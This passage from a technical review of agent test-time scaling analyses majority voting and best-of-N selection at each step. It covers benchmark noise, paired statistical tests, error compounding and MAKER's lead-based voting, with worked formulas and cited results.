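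A one-point gain in success rate means one more completed task in every hundred, but the agent spends the extra tokens on all hundred. On WebArena-Lite, each additional completed task therefore takes about 10 million extra tokens when N goes from 1 to 5, and 58 million when N goes from 5 to 10. Even the smaller figure is about 40 times the roughly 250,000 tokens that the single-candidate agent uses per completed task.

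### Which differences could be chance

On WebArena-Lite, 165 tasks and three runs make 495 attempts per setting. The four percentages correspond to 192, 210, 214 and 213 successes, so the decline from N = 10 to N = 20 is one fewer success. Elsewhere in the same paper, Lee and colleagues list slightly different voting results, with success rising from 40.2% at N = 3 to 42.8% at N = 5, 43.2% at N = 10 and 43.8% at N = 20. In both sets of results, success changes little after N = 5.

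The 4.4-point gain from one candidate to ten is also less certain than it looks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of error in such comparisons. Prediction noise occurs because the same model can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. Data noise occurs because a different set of equally suitable tasks would have given a different score. Repeating the runs reduces only the prediction noise. Using the same tasks for both settings reduces the data noise, because a hard task tends to be hard however many candidates are sampled.

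From more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang derives a rule of thumb. If two models each attempt the same $n$ tasks once, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about as large as that of one score:

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p$ = 0.388 and $n$ = 165, the standard error is 3.8 points. If nearly all of the error is prediction noise, averaging three runs reduces it to 2.2 points. The 4.4-point gain is between 1.2 and 2 standard errors, and researchers usually require about two. Voting probably helped this agent on WebArena-Lite, but the totals alone don't establish it. The task-by-task results could, since two settings of one agent may produce more similar results than two different models do.

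On GoBrowse, the largest difference is 1.1 points and the same rule gives a standard error of 1.1 to 1.8 points, so the whole curve is consistent with no effect. The judge adds further error. Lee and colleagues report that it agrees with human graders about 90% of the time, which implies roughly 34 wrong verdicts on 341 tasks, whereas 1.1 points is fewer than four tasks. Random mistakes by the judge also make any real difference look smaller. If it misgrades 10% of successes and 10% of failures, a true difference of 5 points appears as 4.

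### The decline on Online-Mind2Web

The 7.5-point fall on Online-Mind2Web is harder to dismiss. If the runs at N = 1 and N = 20 are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.226 \cdot 0.774 + 0.151 \cdot 0.849}{300}} \approx 0.032,$$

or 3.2 points. That gives a 95% interval from 1.3 to 13.7 points, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time. The individual decreases of 2.3 to 2.8 points are each too small to be convincing, but all three go in the same direction.

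Lee and colleagues' tests of DeepConf, the confidence-based form of voting, show a similar pattern. On Online-Mind2Web, all three variants fell between N = 3 and N = 10, by 4.7, 3.6 and 4.7 points. The decline is therefore probably real for this agent, although its size is very uncertain.

Missing tasks or changes in the websites could still have distorted the results. At least three of the four voting scores don't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300, so some runs may be missing some tasks. The benchmark also uses live websites, which change and may block automated visitors. If the runs at different N took place on different days, the agent may have faced different conditions.

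Lee and colleagues think vote splitting probably caused the decline, but it could have done so only if their merging model missed many equivalent actions. Human reviewers could test this directly on the saved candidates from the N = 20 run by merging all actions that would have the same effect and recounting the votes. If the winner rarely changes, splitting can't account for much of the decline.

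Splitting favours clicks and scrolls over searches and final answers. If it caused the decline, the share of clicks and scrolls should also exceed their share among candidates by a wider margin in executed actions as N grows. Rerunning the same tasks with better merging would provide the strongest evidence. If success at N = 20 returned to about 22%, splitting would be the main cause.

If it stayed near 15%, a more likely explanation would be that the model's leading action is often wrong on these websites. Lee and colleagues also report that the agent completed 27.4% of the tasks when an arbiter chose among five candidates, compared with 20.2% when a vote decided. Better actions were evidently available at some steps, but that is consistent with both explanations.

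### Other models and agents

The gain on WebArena-Lite did not recur with a second model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The agent completed 34.5% of tasks at N = 1, 33.9% at N = 3 and 34.5% at N = 5, while tokens per task rose from 106,000 to 525,000. Lee and colleagues also tried Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which scored 42.2% with five votes, but they give no single-candidate score for comparison.

They then tested a different design, Plan-and-Act, in which one model call writes a plan and another chooses actions to carry it out. With this design, the developer can sample several plans and several actions for each plan.

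| Plans × actions per plan | Tokens per task | WebArena-Lite | GoBrowse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 104,000 | 38.8% | 83.3% |
| 2 × 4 | 731,000 | 43.2% | 80.6% |
| 4 × 4 | 1.4 million | 43.0% | 81.5% |

Lee and colleagues overstate how well these results confirm that extra sampling gives unreliable gains in more than one kind of agent. The three WebArena-Lite scores are identical to the ordinary agent's scores at N = 1, 10 and 20, which may be a copying error. On GoBrowse, the 2.7-point fall from the first row to the second is about nine tasks, or 1.3 standard errors by Wang's rule. A separate table in the paper lists 82.4% and 81.2% for the same two settings, a fall of only 1.2 points. It also lists 85.3% for four plans with two actions each, which uses the same number of combinations as two plans with four actions each. How a developer divides the samples between plans and actions may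 matter, but differences of this size could also be noise.

In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) independently tested step voting on 62 WebArena tasks. Their agent used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. At each step, it sampled three, five or seven candidate actions and executed the most common one. They call this "best-of-n", but the selection rule is a majority vote. They saw diminishing returns even after tuning the temperature, and stopped at seven candidates because of the cost.

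The same study tested three ways to spend extra computation: voting, longer reasoning before each action, and asking the agent to check its work when it was about to finish. Voting used the most tokens and gained the least. In a comparison that applied each method once, averaged over three runs, task success was 23.8% without any of them, 24.8% with longer reasoning, 25.0% with voting and 26.1% with the check. The results agree with those of Lee and colleagues but add little certainty, because the gain from voting is less than one task out of 62 and the standard error, by Wang's rule, is between 3 and 5 points. The MiniHouse test in *Don't Overthink It* (2026) has only 30 tasks.

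Other studies increase the number of candidates but use a different selector, so their curves are weak evidence about voting. In *GTA1* (2025), for example, a judge model picks one of the proposed actions at each step. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026) tests phone agents that choose actions using a world model, which predicts the screen that each candidate would lead to. When the world model produced images, step accuracy was still rising at 16 candidates. When it described the next screen in text, adding candidates helped less because the descriptions became hard to tell apart. Both results come from the same kind of agent, so the shape of the curve can depend on how the agent chooses.

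These success rates don't show what the best current agents can do. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model from OpenAI, five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop computer work. The average score was 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs. This score is not directly comparable with those above, which come from web benchmarks.

The repeated runs also suggest that such an agent has less to gain from resampling. It fully completed 87.2% of the tasks in a single run, and 88.0% at least once in five runs. So for nearly every task, it either succeeded reliably or failed all five times. Voting at each step could still lead to actions that none of the five runs tried, so the success rate could exceed 88.0%, but resampling the same model seems unlikely to raise it much on those tasks.

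### How many runs a comparison needs

A single run per setting is rarely enough to choose N, because scores vary between runs of the same setting. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measured this variation on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, by running each of 12 configurations ten times. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the difference a developer wants to detect, the number of runs required for each setting is

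$$r = \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level. With the study's median $\sigma$ of 1.5 points, it takes two runs per setting to detect a 5-point difference, nine for a 2-point difference, and 36 for a 1-point difference.

Smaller benchmarks need more runs, because $\sigma$ grows as the number of tasks falls. If individual tasks on WebArena-Lite vary as much as those on SWE-Bench Verified, $\sigma$ is about 2.6 points for its 165 tasks. Detecting a 2-point difference between N = 5 and N = 10 would then take 27 runs per setting and, at Lee and colleagues' token counts, about 6 billion tokens. Detecting a 5-point difference between N = 1 and N = 5 would take five runs per setting and about 460 million tokens. Most developers can afford the 460-million-token test but not the 6-billion-token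 one.

The formula covers only prediction noise, so it applies to a difference on those particular tasks. Repeating a run doesn't show how the agent would do on other tasks. For a fixed number of attempts, adding new tasks is better than repeating old ones, if suitable ones are available, because new tasks reduce both prediction noise and the noise from the choice of tasks. A few repeats are still useful for measuring how much results vary from run to run.

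Pairing also makes it possible to detect smaller differences. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, almost the same size as WebArena-Lite. For two models that each answer about half of the questions correctly, an unpaired comparison of single runs can detect a difference only if it is at least about 11 points. Comparing their answers question by question lowers this minimum to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

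### A test procedure

A developer can use the following procedure to compare values of N:

1. Decide how large a gain would justify the extra cost. Without this figure, there is no way to tell whether a test is large enough.
2. Fix everything except N: the model version, prompt, temperature, step limit, tie-breaking rule and method of merging equivalent actions. Changing the merging rule halfway through would make it impossible to attribute a difference to N.
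3. Choose tasks that resemble the agent's real work, and run all of them at every N. Include N = 1. Restore the environment to the same state before each attempt.
4. Mix the settings in time. Running all the N = 1 attempts first and all the N = 10 attempts a week later would confuse the effect of N with changes to the websites or the model service.
5. Repeat every setting the same number of times, with fresh random samples.
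6. Save every candidate in its original wording, along with its group, the winning action, the tokens used and the result of the task. Count attempts that crash or time out as failures at every N instead of dropping them.
7. For each pair of settings, report the difference in task success with a paired interval, and the difference in cost per task.
8. Confirm the chosen N on tasks that played no part in choosing it.

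The last item matters because picking the highest of several noisy scores overstates how well the chosen N performs. Suppose four values of N are equally good and each mean score has a standard error of 1.5 points, about what three runs on 165 tasks would give. The highest of the four scores will then be about 1.5 points too high on average.

The paired interval uses $d_i$, the share of successful attempts on task $i$ at the larger N minus the share at the smaller N. The average of the $d_i$ is the estimated gain, and its standard error is $s_d/\sqrt{n}$, where $s_d$ is their standard deviation and $n$ is the number of tasks. A paired bootstrap gives a similar interval by drawing $n$ tasks at random with replacement, recalculating the average gain, and repeating this thousands of times. All attempts at the same task have to stay together, because treating three runs of 165 tasks as 495 separate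 tasks would usually make the result look more certain than it is.

If each task is attempted once at each N, an exact McNemar test is another option. It uses only the tasks that succeed at one N and fail at the other, and computes how likely a split at least that uneven would be if both directions were equally likely. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of when a small model should hand a step to a larger one, reports both this test and a paired bootstrap on identical tasks.

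An invented example shows why the result for each task matters. An agent completes 80 of 200 tasks at N = 1 and 90 at N = 5. If it gained 15 tasks and lost 5, the standard error of the 5-point gain is 2.2 points, and the McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.04. If it gained 35 and lost 25, the standard error is 3.9 points and the p-value is about 0.25. The totals are the same in both cases, but only the first, with fewer changed tasks, gives reasonable evidence that voting helped.

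Li and colleagues use a paired bootstrap to locate the point where extra computation stops helping. Their experiment increased the amount of text an agent could accumulate, but the method also applies to the number of candidates, N. They increase the budget in stages and calculate a lower confidence limit for the gain at each stage. The plateau begins after the last increase whose lower limit is above zero. For Qwen3-235B on 189 search tasks, the increases up to 112,000 tokens passed this test and the increase to 128,000 did not.

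A small test will tend to show a plateau too early under this rule, because the lower limit can easily fall below zero even when the gain is real. On WebArena-Lite, even the 3.6-point gain from N = 1 to N = 5 might not pass. The upper limit is more informative for choosing N. If it is below the gain that would justify sampling more candidates, the developer can stop increasing N. If the interval includes both zero and a worthwhile gain, the result is inconclusive, and the developer can add tasks or keep the smaller N.

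Sharing samples between settings can make a test more precise with less compute. To compare N = 5 with N = 10, the program samples ten candidates at each step and takes one majority vote among the first five and another among all ten. As long as the two votes give the same action, a single run serves for both settings. At the first disagreement, the program copies the environment and continues one run with five candidates per step and the other with ten. Tasks on which the votes never disagree have the same result in both settings, so they add no noise to the comparison.

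The developer can also use the saved votes to calculate the largest possible difference in task success, which is the share of tasks with at least one disagreement. If the votes disagree at 2% of steps, independently of one another, about 18% of ten-step tasks contain a disagreement. The actual difference will usually be much smaller, since some disagreements don't affect the result and others help one setting as often as the other. This design requires an environment that the program can copy, such as a virtual machine or a self-hosted website. On live websites, the developer has to run the settings separately and accept the extra noise.

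## From a better vote at each step to success on the whole task

If an agent must get every action right, and each is right with probability $s$ independently of the others, it completes a task of $T$ steps with probability $s^T$. Over 15 steps, raising $s$ by two percentage points, from 0.95 to 0.97, raises the probability of completing the task by 17 points, from 0.46 to 0.63.

Fortuna and Bertalanič call tasks in which every step must succeed conjunctive, a term from the psychologist Ivan Steiner's classification of group work. Voting looks very effective on these tasks. With two possible actions, a majority vote of three raises the success rate per step from 0.97 to 0.997, and the success rate for a 15-step task from 0.63 to 0.96.

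### One misleading step in fifteen

That calculation assumes all the steps are alike. Suppose instead that the model proposes the right action with probability 0.97 at 14 steps and 0.35 at the fifteenth, where it proposes a particular wrong action more often than the right one.

| N | Average step success | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.929 | 0.228 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.949 | 0.234 |
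| 9 | 0.945 | 0.172 |
| 25 | 0.937 | 0.060 |

With 25 candidates, the agent chooses more right actions on average than with one, but it completes only about a quarter as many tasks. The 14 easy steps barely improve beyond three candidates, while the misleading step, which every run must pass through, keeps getting worse. Raising the average step success to the 15th power would predict a task success of 38% at N = 25, six times the actual rate. A developer who measures only average step success could therefore choose an N that makes the agent complete fewer tasks.

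### Errors the agent can undo

Many wrong actions don't end the task. An agent that opens the wrong page, for example, can go back. If the agent notices and reverses half of its errors, a step success rate of 0.95 is effectively 0.975, and task success over 15 steps is 0.68 instead of 0.46. Raising the step success rate from 0.95 to 0.97 then adds 11 percentage points to task success instead of 17, because the agent would have repaired some of the errors that voting prevents. Each repair still takes extra steps, which matters if the agent has a step limit.

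*When to Intervene?* (2026) measured how quickly agents recover from their own errors. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks, where the longest took 78, and three steps on web tasks, where the longest took 48. On the same tasks, the share of errors the agent recovered from was 20.6 percentage points higher with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than with Claude 3.7. If newer models keep getting better at recovering, preventing a recoverable error will add less to task success.

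Recovery also depends on how the program reports the error. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a tool failed temporarily and the right response was to call it again. Qwen3-32B did so in 32% of test conversations when the error appeared in the tool's output, and in 92% when the program removed the failed call and put a note in the user's turn instead. These were greedy actions, and the most frequently sampled action might have differed in some cases, but a vote is unlikely to match that improvement. The same change hurt some models when the right response was to stop. Qwen2.5-7B's rate of correct responses fell from 100% to 30%, and adding one sentence of guidance brought it back to 100%.

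### Errors that change later steps

A wrong action also enters the context for every later step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes, an effect it calls self-conditioning. The effect also appeared in larger models. Voting at each turn improved Gemma 3 12B only minimally, whereas showing the model fewer of its past turns helped significantly. Leaving out older turns is suitable only for tasks in which the model doesn't need them.

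Models that reason at length may avoid self-conditioning. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes an experiment in which switching on the reasoning mode of Qwen3 models removed it. Where self-conditioning occurs, the formula $s^T$ understates the benefit of preventing an early error, because doing so also makes the later steps easier. It also understates the harm when a vote replaces a right action with a wrong one.

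Some early errors cause the whole task to fail without making any later step harder. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to find a Pennsylvania filming location for "The Chair" but followed the wrong link at step 3, to "The Chair (2007 film)". An agent can read that page correctly and still report the wrong place. More votes at later steps wouldn't help unless they led the agent to question whether it was on the right page. More votes at step 3 would help only if the model usually chose the right link.

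Such errors can stay hidden for a long time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found that the first error in failed research runs was often near the beginning or the end. It also found that an error during a run doesn't always lead to a wrong final answer, so counting errors is a poor substitute for measuring task success.

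More thinking at a decisive step may not reveal the better option. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on choices whose consequences appear only in later work, and accuracy fell as the consequences moved further away. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest changed accuracy by −0.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. The experiment didn't include voting, but if the deciding evidence isn't in the context yet, drawing more samples from that context can't supply it.

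### A million steps without an error

The best case for step voting is a system called MAKER. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has $2^{20}-1$ = 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly.

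For each move, the program does the following:

1. It gives the model the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. The model writes the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The program discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and samples again.
4. It keeps sampling until one response, meaning a move together with its resulting position, has $k$ more votes than any other.
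5. It passes the winning position to the next model call.

The fourth item replaces a fixed N with a required lead. To calculate how often this rule picks the right response, suppose that there are only two, a right one with probability $p$ and a wrong one with probability $1-p$. Take any sequence of votes in which the right response wins after the wrong one has received $w$ votes. The right one then has $w+k$ votes, and the sequence has probability $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong response wins, with probability $p^w(1-p)^{w+k}$. The first sequence is $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$ times as likely as the second, whatever the value of $w$, so the same ratio holds for all sequences together. One of the two responses must eventually win, and therefore

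$$\Pr(\text{right response wins}) = \frac{r^k}{1+r^k}, \qquad r = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For a task of $T$ steps with no room for error, task success is this expression to the power of $T$. If $p$ = 0.99 at each of the 1,048,575 steps, the results are:

| Required lead k | Errors per step | Chance of no error in the whole task | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 1.0 |
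| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 0.34 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.99 | 4.1 |

Raising $k$ from 3 to 4 adds about one vote per step and turns a probable failure into a near-certain success. Each extra vote in the required lead makes errors 99 times rarer, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The rule samples many times only at steps where the votes are close, whereas a majority vote with a fixed $N$ would need nine candidates at every step to reach about the same reliability as $k$ = 4.

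Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without a reasoning mode. They sampled the first response at temperature zero and the rest at 0.1. In trials on a sample of steps, the model was wrong 0.22% of the time. At that error rate, $k$ = 3 gives a 99% chance of a perfect run, above their target of 95%.

The cost table in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* projects about $3,500 for this setup. It also shows that a model that is cheaper per token can cost more overall if its error rate means it needs more votes. The smaller gpt-4.1-nano costs a quarter as much per token but was wrong 36% of the time, so it would need a lead of 29 votes and cost about $41,900.

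### What made the puzzle suitable for voting

According to Meyerson and colleagues, the main condition is that at every step the model must be likely to produce a right response, and no wrong response may be more likely. The puzzle and the way they divided it up made this condition easy to meet. Each call handled a single move. The strategy allowed only one right move at each step, so right votes didn't split between alternatives. The prompt gave the position of every disk and left out the reasoning behind earlier moves.

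Errors at the same step were also close to independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step was wrong both times. The full run had more repeated errors than chance would produce, and discarding suspicious responses removed some of them. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, and shorter ones about 0.1% of the time.

One step needed 18 votes. The right move was to put disk 2 on top of disk 13. In the wrong responses that the paper prints, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and moved disk 13 instead. These responses agreed on the move but wrote the resulting position in two different ways, and the program counted them as different. Vote splitting usually hurts the right action, but here it divided the votes for a wrong move, so it can only have helped.

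The experiment leaves out much of what makes ordinary agent tasks difficult. The model didn't have to find a strategy or discover the state of its environment, and a short conventional program can solve the same puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test execution separately from planning. They also tried a version that breaks up the problem by itself, which multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without errors and reached 95% on six-digit numbers, but multiplication has a single right answer too. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an article from the company whose lab built MAKER, suggests using such systems in hospitals, factories and government, though few tasks there come with a known strategy and a complete description of the current state.

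### The same rule on a harder puzzle

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) studied a case where only the main condition fails. They tested Checkers Jumping, in which $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers on a single row have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. The solution takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. As in MAKER, each call handled one move, and the prompt included the strategy and the full position. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle.

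| Checkers per colour | Moves | One response per move | Lead of 3 votes | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Voting helped greatly at 143 moves and failed completely at 195, but the number of moves can't explain the difference, because MAKER had completed more than a million. At most steps o4-mini was almost never wrong, but with 12 or more checkers per colour, it was wrong more than half the time at a few steps. For example, it often left out a checker when writing out a long row of red ones.

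The formula for the lead rule also covers steps where a wrong response is more likely than the right one. If the right response has a probability of 0.4 and there is one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right one 23% of the time when it requires a lead of three votes, and less than 2% of the time when it requires a lead of ten. A single such step therefore limits the success rate of the whole run, and requiring a larger lead lowers that limit.

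If the first responses at a step disagree, LEAD, Pushkin and Abbé's own method, has the model write out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and also from the previous one. The program then takes a vote on the current move across these longer sequences. The model gets some steps wrong in isolation but right when it reaches them from an earlier position. LEAD solved puzzles that the simpler vote never did, but it used about four to five times as many tokens as the vote with a lead of three and still failed in 44% of runs with 12 checkers per colour. Different models had trouble with different steps, so a vote across several models might avoid some of these failures, though Pushkin and Abbé didn't test one.

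### Voting over complete runs

A developer can also let the agent finish several runs and then vote among them. If the vote compares whole sequences of actions, few will match, because errors compound before the votes are counted. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, if each move is correct with probability $p$ = 0.99 and the required lead in votes stays the same, voting on blocks of 100 moves costs 2.7 times as much as voting on single moves, and voting on blocks of 1,000 moves costs about 23,000 times as much.

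Comparing only the final answers avoids this problem, because runs that take different routes can still reach the same answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* tested such a vote with four models on 200 questions from HotpotQA. The agents could search for article titles, retrieve a text or give an answer. Each model attempted every question ten times at temperature 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total, and the votes used these saved runs. The table gives percentages.

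| Model | Accuracy, 1 run | Accuracy, vote of 3 | Accuracy, vote of 10 | Accuracy when 3 runs agree | Questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 75.6 | 78.0 | 87.2 | 46.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 83.5 | 87.8 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 72.3 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 35.3 |

Voting over three runs added 2.0 points to Llama's accuracy, 0.7 to Claude's, 0.5 to GPT-5's and 0.1 to Gemini's. Voting over ten runs added less than one point for GPT-5 and slightly lowered Gemini's accuracy.

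The study attributes the small gains to consistently wrong behaviour, where a model follows at most two different action sequences in ten runs and its most common answer is wrong. This accounted for 61% of Claude's errors, or about 20 of 33 questions, but only 25% of Llama's. The study proposes that an early wrong action, such as a search for the wrong person, commits the run to a wrong path. If most runs start with the same wrong search, a vote at the end will select the answer it led to.

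This fits the contrast between Claude and Llama, but not Gemini, which had a lower share of consistently wrong errors than Claude but gained nothing from voting. Gemini's errors often came from runs that took varied routes, but all three runs gave the same wrong answer on about 17% of the questions. Runs can therefore take different actions and still make the same error.

The study also contrasts its gains of 0 to 2 points with the 5 to 17 points reported for self-consistency on single answers, and concludes that voting works less well for agents. But the earlier gains came from older models and mostly from other kinds of question. Even without an agent, the gain was only 0.4 points in Loo's test, where an arbiter chose among 20 single answers to each HotpotQA question. Differences in the questions and models could therefore explain much of the gap.

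### Answering only when the runs agree

The same three runs were more useful for deciding when to withhold an answer. When all three of Claude's runs agreed, its accuracy was 87.8%, 6.3 points higher than a single run's. The improvement was 8.5 points for GPT-5, 13.6 for Llama and 1.2 for Gemini.

The unanimity rule leaves many questions unanswered. A single Claude run answers all 200 questions and on average gets 163 right and 37 wrong. With the rule, Claude answers about 124, of which 109 are right and 15 wrong. The rule prevents 22 wrong answers but also withholds 54 right ones. It makes sense if a wrong answer is much more harmful than no answer, or if a person can take over the remaining questions.

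Some of the disagreement between runs may only have been in the wording. Claude's accuracy falls from 81.5% to 43.6% if its answers have to match the reference text exactly, so it often words answers differently from the reference and could also word them differently from run to run. There were also scoring errors. An annotator judged about 30% of the consistently wrong answers to the hardest questions to be right answers in another form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

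### When votes compound into success

If an agent can't undo its errors, then with unlimited votes it completes only the tasks in which the right action is the model's most likely choice at every step that matters. The share of such tasks depends on both the number of misleading steps, where a wrong action is most likely, and how they are distributed. Suppose that 2% of steps are misleading and every task has 15 steps. If the misleading steps are scattered at random, 74% of tasks contain none, so task success can't exceed 74%. If they all occur in one tenth of the tasks, three in each, the limit is 90%.

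Voting improves success on the whole task most when the task is long, each step has one right action that the model usually finds, and errors are hard to repair later. An agent that copies 40 fields from an invoice into a form is close to this case. If it copies each field correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 67% of forms with one candidate per field and 99% with three. Voting is much less promising for choosing which of several sources to trust, because the model may prefer the same wrong source in most samples and the choice may determine everything that follows. The web tasks on which Lee and colleagues varied N contain both kinds of step, which may partly explain why their results differed between benchmarks.

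A developer can find out which kind of step causes an agent's failures. For each of a few dozen failed single-candidate runs, a reviewer finds the first wrong action that the agent didn't recover from. The program then restores the context just before that action and samples 20 new candidates. If the right action gets the most votes, the original error was bad luck, and voting would usually have prevented it. If a wrong action gets the most votes, sampling more candidates at that step would make the failure more likely.

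## Comparing majority voting with best-of-N selection

When a wrong action wins the vote, the right one may still be among the candidates, and best-of-N selection can recover it. The program samples N candidates as before, but a selector scores each one, and the agent takes the action with the highest score, however few votes it has. The result depends on how often the candidates include a right action and how often the selector scores it highest.

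### Coverage

If the model proposes the right action with probability $p$, all N independent candidates miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$. Coverage, the chance that at least one candidate is right, is therefore

$$C_N = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

Suppose the model proposes the right action with probability 0.1, one particular wrong action with probability 0.6, and various other wrong actions with the remaining 0.3. Doubling N from ten to twenty raises coverage, the probability that at least one candidate is the right action, from 0.65 to 0.88. But the right action wins the vote less often, at most 1.6% of the time with ten candidates and about 0.1% with twenty.

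A selector's step success rate is coverage multiplied by its accuracy on steps with at least one correct candidate. Coverage is 88% at N = 20, so even a perfect selector would succeed on only 88% of steps.

The formula applies to one step or one task. Using it with an average success rate greatly overestimates coverage, because some tasks fail almost every time. In Li and colleagues' tests of general agents, five models solved an average of 19.1% of search tasks in one run. From that average, the formula predicts 57% coverage for four runs, but measured coverage was 29.7%. Developers should measure coverage directly instead of calculating it from an average.

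Coverage can also be high when a model is no better than chance at choosing actions. If one of five buttons is right, an agent that clicks at random has 89% coverage with ten candidates, but a selector would have to identify the right button without any help from the agent's choices.

### Early results with verifiers and repeated sampling

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used best-of-N on grade-school maths. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict whether a sampled solution was right, using solutions labelled by whether the final answer was correct. For each test problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. With this method, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model trained to answer directly.

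Accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to about 400, then fell. The paper's explanation is that a larger sample is more likely to contain a wrong solution that fools the verifier. The paper also tested a mixture of the two methods, in which only the highest-scoring solutions could vote. Letting the top three to five vote worked best with 100 solutions, and letting about the top 30 vote worked best with 3,200.

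In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how far coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, can rise. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming tasks, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. Software tests can identify a working attempt on such tasks. On maths problems without such a check, the accuracy of majority voting and trained scoring models levelled off after a few hundred samples while coverage kept rising. Majority voting had levelled off in much the same way with Minerva.

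### How selector errors limit or reverse the gain

Imagine a judge that approves a right candidate with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$, after which the program picks an approved candidate at random. As N grows, the chance of picking a right one approaches

$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b}.$$

With $p$ = 0.1, $a$ = 0.9 and $b$ = 0.1, the limit is 50%, even though the judge is right 90% of the time about both right and wrong candidates. Wrong candidates are nine times as common as right ones, so the judge approves as many wrong candidates as right ones. Cutting $b$ to 0.01 raises the limit to 91%. If right actions are rare, a developer gains far more from a judge that seldom approves wrong actions than from extra candidates.

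This calculation assumes that the judge's errors on different candidates are independent. In practice, the judge will usually give identical actions the same score, so if it approves one copy of the most common wrong action, it will approve every copy.

Best-of-N can also get worse as N grows, as it did for Cobbe and colleagues. In the earlier example, suppose the selector scores one of the rarer wrong actions, which has probability 0.02, above the right action but ranks everything else correctly. Best-of-N then succeeds whenever the candidates include the right action but not that wrong one, which has probability $0.98^N - 0.88^N$.

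| N | Coverage | Majority vote, at most | Best-of-N with this selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

Best-of-N success peaks at 0.60 with 17 candidates. Beyond that, the right action is nearly always among the candidates already, so adding more mostly makes the deceptive action more likely to appear. A majority vote would almost never choose an action that the model proposes with probability 0.02, but it also rejects right actions that the model rarely proposes. Voting therefore fails when the model often makes the same error, while best-of-N fails when the selector prefers a wrong action, even one the model seldom proposes.

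### A selector that looks at the screen

The most detailed comparison on agents comes from Fan and colleagues, whose method, Bel, selects among the actions of agents that work from screenshots. The procedure at each step is:

1. The program takes the greedy action and eight samples at temperature 1.0, then merges duplicates.
2. It draws each click as a translucent red circle on its own copy of the screenshot. Actions without a position, such as scrolling, appear only as text beside the unmarked screenshot.
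3. It asks Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for fixed answers, whether each action is correct and should be executed.
4. It keeps the greedy action unless that action's probability is below a threshold and the best alternative leads by at least a set margin.

The fourth item protects the agent from some of the selector's mistakes, because the agent fails a step when the selector replaces a correct greedy action with a wrong one. With GUI-R1-3B, a small model trained to operate screens, this rule had the highest average step success of the variants tested, and it changed far fewer actions than always choosing the highest-scoring action.

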